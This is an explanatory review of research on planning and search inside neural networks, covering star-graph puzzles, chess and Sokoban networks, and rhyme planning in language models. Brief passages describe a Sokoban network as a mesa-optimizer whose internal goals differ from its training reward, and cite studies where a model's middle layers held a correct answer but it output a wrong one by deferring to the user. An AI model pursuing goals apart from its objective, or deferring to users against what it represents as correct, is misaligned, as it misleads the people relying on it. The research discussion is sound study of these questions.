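Frydenlund reproduced the failure, then removed the shortcut by training models to output only the first node. They still performed at chance. Easy tokens are therefore not what stops a model from learning the hard one. Bachmann and Nagarajan agree, and ran the same test in the final version of their paper. They claim that the shortcut wastes the information in the later nodes. Frydenlund asks why the model needs that information when it already has the goal.

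Part of the answer is how the puzzle presents the graph. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm together and put the start and goal before the graph, a small left-to-right transformer learned the task in all 11 training runs, for every number of arms from two to five. When the edges were in random order, it failed in every run. A left-to-right model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it needs different rules depending on which of two connecting edges comes first.

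Memorization is also part of the problem. A random graph almost never appears in training with two different goals, so the model can fit its training examples through accidental links between labels without learning that the goal decides the answer. When Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals, a larger network in which every token can use every other token learned the task with shuffled edges in 91% to 100% of runs. An encoder-decoder model, which reads the graph in both directions but still learns by next-token prediction, succeeded in up to 45% of runs, so next-token training does not always fail. Left-to-right models never succeeded with shuffled edges, although Frydenlund proved that some weights would solve the task.

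*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* describes a training method that works better for this type. During training, extra output layers, called heads, predict tokens further ahead from the same activations. The finished model doesn't use them and still produces one token at a time. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with half a million examples. Models with ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they had.

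The paper proves why this helps in the smallest case, a two-layer network and a path of three nodes. The extra head has to predict the last node of the path, the goal, which teaches the first layer to find the goal in the input. The second layer can then learn to look up the node before it. In ordinary training, the two layers receive a single mixed signal, which makes it hard for either to learn its part. The paper also reports the same backward pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms.

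Multi-token training also helps when there is no copying shortcut to block. On binary trees, where the path branches at every node and copying doesn't work, ordinary training made some progress, but multi-token training did better in most settings. The benefit varies greatly between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model learned to predict seven tokens. On Countdown, it rose only from 60% to 65%. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a version of multi-token prediction, so the criticism of pure next-token training does not apply to every large model.

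### Searching a whole graph at once

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a case in which a transformer learns to search inside its activations. They trained small transformers to name a next node on a route to a goal in directed graphs of many shapes, where routes can split and rejoin. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps a model must search to tell the right route from the wrong ones.

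The model's performance depended heavily on its training examples. Randomly generated graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two steps, and a model trained on them did poorly when the goal was further away. So the researchers built a balanced set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple rules of thumb did not help. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on new graphs of up to 41 nodes.

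To find out how it worked, they changed individual attention weights (which control how much one token draws on another) and parts of the input, and recorded which changes affected the answer. The result was a procedure they call path merging. The activations for each node store the set of nodes that it can reach, and each layer combines these sets. In a chain A → B → C → D → E, it can work like this:

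1. After the first layer, each node's set contains its direct neighbour. A has B, B has C, C has D, and D has E.
2. In the second layer, each node adds the set of the furthest node it knows. A adds B's set and reaches C, while C adds D's set and reaches E.
3. In the third layer, A adds C's set and reaches E.

A's reach has grown from one step to two and then to four. It can double with every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 32 steps. The procedure can also run backwards, with each node storing the nodes that lead to it. The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have, probably because they had more layers than the task required. This may explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but no further.

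Path merging is search in activations, but it explores from every node at the same time and doesn't need to backtrack. It is much clearer evidence of such search than Qin and colleagues' Countdown models provided, because the researchers traced the procedure inside the network instead of inferring it from correct answers. They neither programmed the procedure nor showed the model records of a search, but they did carefully design the mix of training examples that made it learnable.

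Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer models for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not reliably help. On graphs of 31 nodes, they reached a mediocre solution faster, but their size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to find a good one.

Written steps made the task easier. When the model only had to continue a depth-first search already in its input, three layers were enough, but it still struggled as the graphs grew. The theorems about chain of thought imply that some set of weights can do this task too, so the difficulty again seems to come from training.

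### The depth ceiling

Bachmann and Nagarajan reported complete failure on graph puzzles, while Saparov and colleagues reported near-perfect search. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tried to explain the difference in *The Depth Ceiling*. They distinguish a model's ability to discover a procedure when training rewards only the right final answer from its ability to execute that procedure once it has it.

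Their puzzle is the star graph with shuffled edges, and the model outputs only the first node. The number of steps is the number of nodes on an arm, not counting the start, so the example above has three. Two-step graphs do not count, because the first node is next to the goal and a single lookup finds it. The researchers trained each model on graphs of only one depth so it could not build up from easier cases.

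They adjusted for lucky guesses with a score they call skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of arms. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. A model passed a given depth if its skill was clearly above chance for at least one number of arms between two and ten. This is a generous standard, and a pass does not mean that the model is reliable at that depth.

| Model and test | Deepest level passed |
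|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B, fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, prompted without examples | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with three solved examples | 7 steps |
| Best models trained on five steps, tested on deeper graphs | 8 steps |
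| Qwen models trained to write out the path backwards | 20 steps, the most attempted |

The small transformer's success at three steps is compatible with the earlier failures. Frydenlund's arms had five nodes including the start, so they were four steps long by this count, and the small transformer also failed at four. Too few layers is an unlikely explanation, because increasing the number from 8 to 16 or 32 made no difference. A two-armed, four-step graph also has only nine nodes, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that 32 layers can suffice for 64, although that proof allows some attention in both directions.

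Training followed the same course in small and large models. A model first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which gives chance accuracy. Then its accuracy either jumped to nearly perfect or stayed at chance. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it memorized the training graphs. This is what we would expect from Bachmann and Nagarajan's all-or-nothing argument.

Larger models mainly did better at handling more arms. The small transformer failed on ten-armed graphs even at three steps, while every fine-tuned language model solved these graphs. GPT-4o solved a ten-armed, three-step graph with 31 nodes but failed on a two-armed, six-step graph with 13, so the obstacle was the number of steps that depend on each other rather than the size of the graph.

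Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a frontier model from March 2026, with its reasoning switched off. They could only prompt it, because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for it. With three solved examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. On two-armed graphs with six steps, it named the right node about 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At eight steps, it did no better than guessing. The exact limit is uncertain because each GPT puzzle type had only 100 test graphs, and newer models may be able to search more steps ahead.

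Models can fail to discover a search procedure that they are able to run. The clearest evidence comes from testing models on graphs that require more steps than those they were trained on. Models trained only on graphs requiring six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but the best models trained on five-step graphs could also solve graphs at those depths.

Execution had limits too. When fine-tuned models failed on deeper graphs, they often chose a node on the correct arm other than the first one. This accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. The models had apparently worked back from the goal along the correct arm but stopped before reaching the first node.

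Almost all the difficulty disappeared when the researchers trained Qwen models to write out the nodes from the goal backwards. The models learned 20-step graphs after about 20 training updates. The researchers then tried to train the small transformer to carry out the procedure in its activations, by deleting the written nodes one at a time as training continued. This raised the number of steps it could do without writing from three to six on graphs with two arms, but brought no improvement on graphs with more arms.

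### Building up from short paths

Xu and colleagues use the same distinction to explain Saparov and colleagues' success. Searching one step deeper in a graph means doing the same lookup once more. A model trained on easy and hard graphs together can learn the lookup on short paths and then extend it to longer ones. Small models trained on mixed depths reached at least 15 steps in a single pass this way, about twice as many as GPT-5.4.

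This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of experiments differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues trained small models on hundreds of millions of examples and let each token use information from every other token. Xu and colleagues trained their small transformer on 100,000 examples and let each token use information from earlier tokens but not from later ones, a restriction that Frydenlund found important. GPT-4o received only 100 training examples. Xu and colleagues accept that more data might raise the ceiling, but they consider this unlikely because the failures were so abrupt and more data did not help the open models. An experiment that changed only the mix of depths would show how much the mix contributes to the difference in results.

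If the explanation is right, the distinction between learned and imposed search depends partly on the training data. People can determine whether a model learns a search procedure by choosing its training problems, even if they never write the procedure down.

### From toy graphs to ordinary language

Star graphs are designed to contain no hints about which way to go, but real problems usually contain some. A mathematician can often tell that one approach looks more promising, and a programmer can guess a function's purpose from its name. Such hints could let a model choose a good first step with less looking ahead, or provide partial credit during training, which star graphs do not. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the ceiling applies beyond planning puzzles. Frydenlund doubts that the star-graph failure will appear in tasks where the model does not have to rebuild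 a structure from shuffled pieces.

These experiments also put the graph in the prompt, whereas much of a language model's knowledge is in its weights. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) studied models that had to store the graph in their weights. The models were given only the names of two nodes and had to predict whether a path leads from one to the other. During training, the models learned the graph from many such pairs.

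The models did well on grids, where every edge leads one place further along some dimension. In a two-dimensional grid, a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate goes down, so there is a path from (1, 1) to (3, 2) but not from (3, 1) to (2, 4). A model that learns each node's coordinates can answer by comparing two pairs of numbers, without following a path. The models struggled on graphs made of many separate chains, where no such simple comparison works, and making them larger helped much less than it did on grids.

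The same could happen in language. A model may have learned a representation that lets it reach an answer in one step when the problem seems to require many. So a ceiling of seven or eight steps on star graphs does not translate into a number of sentences, deductions or chess moves.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the copying shortcut might also harm storytelling. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The writer has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. A model in training sees the conflict and the backstory before it predicts the resolution, so it could learn to write a resolution that fits them without learning to plan one in advance. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to invent conflicts and backstories at random and then force an ending onto them. They did not test this and say it would be hard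 to test. Language models do appear to prepare some later words in advance, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse, so the shortcut does not prevent all planning in ordinary text.

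## Evidence from inside game-playing networks

Bachmann and Nagarajan's storytelling example is hard to test because nobody can say which plan a story should have followed. In chess, a strong engine can compute the best sequence of moves, so researchers can look for specific future moves in a network's activations and test whether those activations affect its current move. Game-playing networks are also a more natural test than star graphs, because they were trained to play well, and a player can do fairly well with rules of thumb.

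### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine, modelled on AlphaZero, that combines a network that proposes moves with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network picks each move in one forward pass through 15 layers, yet its Lichess rating is above 2600. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine the activations for each square separately.

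The researchers used puzzles with a single winning move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. A network could choose the knight move because it resembles other successful attacks, without representing the rook move. To make this less likely, the researchers discarded every puzzle that a smaller version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela got wrong, since it might then be following some other line. About 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles remained.

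Their main method was activation patching, which tests whether a particular part of a network's activations affects its output:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability it gave to the correct move.
2. They made a small change to the board that altered the network's choice, ran the network again, and saved its activations. In the example, the change was on h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the black king.
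3. They ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. They measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. A sharp fall means that the replaced activations carried information the network needed.

They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela and little effect on the smaller network, so that the test would pick out whatever made Leela better.

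In the early layers, the changed square mattered most. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the network computes its output from there. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move unexpectedly became important. The researchers measured effects in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

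The second line of evidence concerns attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The researchers cut this connection by setting one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

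Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. The researchers stopped these heads from passing on information about what a piece could do after making the third move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

The third line of evidence is a probe, a small classifier that tests whether particular information can be read from activations. This one estimates where the third move will land, given where the first one does:

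Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax( (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t₁) + c )

t₁ and t₃ are the two landing squares, h_y is the activations for square y, and U, V and c are the probe's learned parameters. The softmax turns the scores for all 64 squares into probabilities. Using the activations after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe's accuracy depended on something Leela had learned.

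In an interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner explains that a probe can pick up information the network never uses, while patching shows that the network uses certain information but leaves it less clear what that information represents. He bases his case on both kinds of evidence together. He notes that the effects were large on average but absent in some puzzles, even after filtering.

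### From look-ahead to search

All these puzzles have one clearly best line of play, so the experiments show planning but not search. Jenner draws the same distinction in a blog post with the same title as the paper (2024). Leela might examine one promising line and, if it fails, fall back on a safe move without comparing any others. He suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines. In a few puzzles with two ways to begin a checkmate, he found that disrupting either one alone left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, while disrupting both lowered it. His team never turned this into a full experiment.

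Cruz (2025) tested alternatives more systematically in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz selected some 600 puzzles, from about four million, in which Leela's probability was split between two first moves, each leading to a different third move. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Leela's activations therefore seem to represent both lines at once. The lines may not interact, however, because probabilities must sum to one, so making one move less likely makes the other more likely even if the network evaluates each line separately.

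Cruz also followed single lines of play further ahead, using patching and probes, and found traces of the fifth move and, much more faintly, of the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. The seventh move seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The effect varied with the type of position and was strongest when the opponent captured a piece on the square that piece had just reached. The same head in layer 12 helped carry information back from the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different distances.

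A commenter on Jenner's post suggested that Leela might instead be recognising patterns several moves long. It may have learned that moving the knight to g6 tends to win when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file, and then learned the exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6. The square h4 would still matter, because the pattern works only if the rook can land there safely. But the network would not be working through the moves, and it would fail on a combination unlike any in its training.

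Jenner replied that the two explanations are ends of a continuum, from memorising one position to running a fully general algorithm, and that Leela is probably somewhere in the middle. Some of the heads his team found are active across many kinds of position, which is hard to explain as a set of separate memorised patterns. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

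Unfamiliar positions partly test whether a model has learned a general procedure, which should still work there. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another chess transformer, with 270 million parameters. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, it adapted to some extent but played worse than programs that search explicitly. These results are consistent with the model using a mixture of general rules and learned patterns, but they come from its play and not from its activations.

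### Solutions that the network finds and then discards

Even if Leela does look ahead, its final move may not follow from what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the same network layer by layer with the logit lens, a method that removes the contributions of later layers and shows which move the network would choose without them. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. After filtering like that of Jenner and colleagues, 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles remained, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. In almost half of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate.

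Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square was again unusually important, and probes read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Look-ahead therefore still occurred in puzzles where the network ultimately chose the wrong move.

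The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. The researchers measured how strongly each layer's preferred moves reflected features such as king safety. Late layers increasingly favoured safe play over attack. To test whether this caused the errors, they calculated the direction in the activations that makes Leela give more weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction shortly before the output. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

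This figure probably overstates how often the network had already found the solution. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved without it. The push seems to make bold moves more likely in general, and bold moves are often correct in puzzles. The middle layers also favor bold moves, so they may sometimes choose a sacrifice without looking ahead. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 gives more direct evidence. Among puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice one layer before the end, the cut removed that move from the top in 30%.

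When the researchers ran Leela's usual training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target doesn't explain the errors. Such positions are rare, and a preference for safety probably helps in most games. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, adding just the final layer raised the rating from 1670 to 2268.

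A network that looks ahead may therefore not act on the result, so a wrong move does not prove that it failed to look ahead. In the full engine, the outer tree search recovers many of the lost solutions, but it needs more computation than it would if it started from the second-to-last layer's move rankings.

### A puzzle-solving agent trained by reward

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward alone. The network has no built-in planner or separate component for predicting the results of its actions. Its three layers run three times before each move, and its activations carry over to the next move, so it can work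 on a plan for longer than one pass.

Bush and colleagues call this planning only if the network forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, and did far better than a probe that received the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the probes' answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

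The researchers then altered these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. Each probe has a vector w for each answer, and adding it to a square's activations g pushes the network towards representing that answer:

g′ = g + w

They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is stronger evidence than the Leela experiments provide. Jenner told Filan in an interview that his team had no result in which adding a probe's vectors made Leela choose a particular different move.

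The plans also improved when the network had more time before acting. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the arrows better matched what it later did. During training, such a pause began to help the network solve more levels at about the time its plans became readable.

Bush and colleagues describe the procedure as parallel search from both ends. The arrows grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, for several boxes at once, until they join. If a route turns out to be blocked, the arrows shift to a longer one, or the network matches the boxes to different targets. They based this description at first on watching plans develop in individual levels.

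### How the search works, connection by connection

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the procedure in the weights of another network of the same design. They found that they could read its plans without a probe. The network's activations include grids with one value for each square, and many of these grids stand for one direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box there will go in that direction. The search runs roughly as follows:

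1. The network sets high values next to the boxes and targets, which start the paths.
2. Learned connections extend each path a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a path and erase its last steps, so another path can take over.
4. Where two paths lead from the same square, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

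The last two steps make this process search as well as planning. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the third step as a form of backtracking. They tested the fourth on a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active in the network at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for the suppression, both stayed active.

The network depends heavily on these grids. Erasing what 59 of them had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 grids that don't hold paths reduced it by 10.5%. When the researchers strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The pattern-recognition account of Leela would not predict this kind of generalisation, though the demonstration was on a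 single level. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had the same main components.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. Its internal values differ slightly from the reward it was trained on. The reward includes a small penalty for every step, but the values on a path don't reflect the path's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects first. The researchers could get the network to take the longer route by making that one connect first.

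### Where each network's procedure came from

Leela developed its look-ahead by imitating tree searches. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to predict the share of visits each move received in searches run by an earlier model. As with AlphaZero, the training target left out the search tree itself, so the network had to develop its own way of reaching the search's results. Leela appears to combine look-ahead with learned recognition of good moves.

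The Sokoban networks learned to search from reward alone, with no search to imitate. People still influenced the result by choosing a design whose activations match the layout of the board and whose layers run repeatedly. The repeated layers aren't strictly necessary, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without them. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

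### How far this carries over to language models

Jenner expects planning in language models to look quite different. The puzzles that showed look-ahead in Leela were about 2.5% of an already selected set, and the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. Chess also has exact rules and a known best line, whereas researchers rarely know the true reason for a language model's next word. They also can't look for a future event in a story at a fixed location, as they can look for a future chess move at its square.

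The networks also differ from language models in design. Every square in Leela can use information from every other square, whereas most language models have the left-to-right restriction that made star graphs hard to learn. The Sokoban network keeps its plan in its activations from one move to the next. A language model can also keep a plan in the text it writes, so it has less need to do all its planning in a single pass.

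The finding about discarded solutions may carry over to language models more readily than the finding about search. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a correct answer was readable in a language model's middle layers, but the output was wrong because the prompt contained false examples or the model deferred to the user. They also suggest that such errors could be hard to train away in reasoning models. Leela's tree search can overrule the network's preferences and supply a better training target, but a reasoning model trained on its own attempts can learn only from solutions that it sometimes produces. If it were biased strongly enough against the right approach, it would never produce a correct solution to be rewarded. Sandmann and colleagues have not tested this suggestion on a language model.

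## Evidence from inside language models

Rhyming verse partly solves the problem Jenner described. The second line of a couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, so researchers know roughly what a plan would contain and where it would take effect. Much of the evidence for planning inside language models therefore comes from couplets.

### A rhyme prepared at the line break

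In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write this line one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and then write a line that leads there.

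To find out which, the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce much of the model's internal calculation in a more readable form. It has 30 million features, units that are usually inactive and often stand for one concept, such as a word or a sound. The researchers then traced how these features influenced one another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

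Next, they tested whether the model used these features. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green" at one position at a time, and the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features supported the word "like" through other features that respond to comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison.

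In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. One couplet, about a bot named Claude, originally ended in "flawed". With "green" injected, it ended "who tried to be helpful and green".

They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's weights, so they have looked for the same behavior in open models.

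### Why reading a future word is not enough

Before these experiments, researchers often treated a model as planning if a probe could predict its later words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this test is too weak. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, the numbers that follow are predictable, but the model doesn't need to plan them. Probes can also pick up information that the model doesn't use, as Jenner noted.

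They propose two conditions for planning, both based on the Claude experiments:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation that causes it to write a particular word or concept later, beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for the later one.

For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the forward condition holds. The backward condition probably fails, because "is" comes next regardless of the capital.

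A choice between "a" and "an" can meet both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the text "Someone who handles financial records is", after a similar sentence about a biologist. The expected noun is "accountant", so the model should write "an", but it has to choose the article before it writes the noun. In Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They activated features that promote "an", and the model wrote "an".

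Setting the planning features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five greatly improved its performance. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common, so a model can often get it right by default.

The "accountant" features push the output towards "an" partly through intermediate features. When the researchers changed the "accountant" features while freezing all the others, the effect was much weaker. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for a second task, in which five dogs become one and the model has to write "there is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

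### Short plans and long plans in Qwen

Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models sometimes chose "an", and the 14B model did so in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The 4B and 8B models had the same kind of planning features as the 14B model, but far fewer were active when these models failed.

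The results were weaker for couplets, which require a longer plan. The researchers collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. In the larger models, the rhyme had little influence on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This made the rhyming sound available in time for the last word.

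The researchers then weakened the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition. To test the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word of the line written under this steering and had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after these words as after the words of the original line, so the steered words had not made the new rhyme noticeably easier to reach.

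A few of the 14B model's couplets did show planning over short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with the common tasks that most reduce training error. They also cite Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that next-token training may not teach models to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it.

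### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they recorded the activations for 85 first lines. They then calculated a steering vector:

s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

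They added this vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Adding it at the last word worked in all the models, and most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one.

To test whether steering had also changed the words before the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Gemma2 9B, for example, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" suggest "light" even without the first line.

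In every model, the missing word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. This result alone could be an effect of topic, since a first line about fear may lead to a second line about darkness, which makes "night" a likely word. The steered couplets are better evidence because the first line stayed the same while the rhyme changed. In those couplets, the missing word belonged to the new rhyme family about as often as it had belonged to the original one in unsteered couplets.

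Steering also changed the article in answers to questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it use "an" less and "a" more, and this kind of shift appeared in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models and starts at one billion parameters, although it is weaker in small models.

### One model that moves the rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and compared what probes can read at the line break with what the model uses.

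In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, but they did much better in couplets. The advantage of predicting the rhyme from the line break rather than from the first word of the second line grew with model size and was clear in the largest model of each family.

To test for causation, the researchers patched in activations from a prompt that differed only in its last word. In one pair of prompts, a woman felt a sense of either "fright" or "fear". When activations from the "fear" prompt were patched into the "fright" prompt, a model could write "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

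In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well for redirecting the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working at around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. At layer 33, patching the line break redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, because it rests on five pairs of prompts. Most of the effect passed through five attention heads, which copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

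No other model showed this change. Even when the researchers replaced the activations of every layer at the line break, at most 7% of the samples switched to the other rhyme. Probes could read the rhyme at that position in several of these models, but the models used the rhyme information from the last word of the first line instead.

### Universal or rare?

The two results are compatible because the researchers intervened at different positions and tested for different things. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so making the activations for "wing" resemble those for "light" is similar to changing the prompt. A model with no advance plan, which used the first line only when it had to produce the rhyme, would also switch rhymes. Steering at the last word therefore can't show by itself that the model chose a rhyme early.

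The line break has no sound, so if a model relies on rhyme information there, it must have carried that information forward from earlier text. Ma and Rui found that models rarely do this. Maar and colleagues found the same when they steered models at the line break, which had a strong effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, a model Ma and Rui did not test.

A model could still plan without using the line break, by attending to the last word of the first line throughout the second line and choosing each word to lead up to the rhyme. The "universal" claim therefore depends on the deleted-line test and the articles.

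| Study | Where the researchers intervened | Evidence they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Line break | A changed ending and changed words before it | Both, in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | Earlier words that make the new rhyme easier to reach | Little in couplets; clear planning for "a" and "an" in the largest model |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word of the first line, or line break | A second line that suggests the rhyme without the first line | Above chance in all 23 models |
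| Ma and Rui | Last word of the first line, or line break | A rhyme that changes when the line break changes | Only in Gemma-3-27B |

Maar and colleagues still appear to disagree with Hanna and Ameisen about backward planning in couplets, even though both groups tested Qwen3 models. The reason is probably that their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued to steer the model, so it could find the new rhyme whatever words were in the middle of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the remaining words could indicate the rhyme. Their test can detect a slight tendency to prepare for the rhyme, which may be common even though strong preparation is not.

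*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows how much the position of an intervention matters. Jacopin used transcoder features to steer Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and at first reported a replication of the Claude finding. In a corrected version, Jacopin explains that the intervention worked at the last token before the rhyme word and did nothing at the line break. In one poem, injecting a feature for "around" at that last token raised the word's probability from almost zero to 46%. This doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition, because "around" was the next word.

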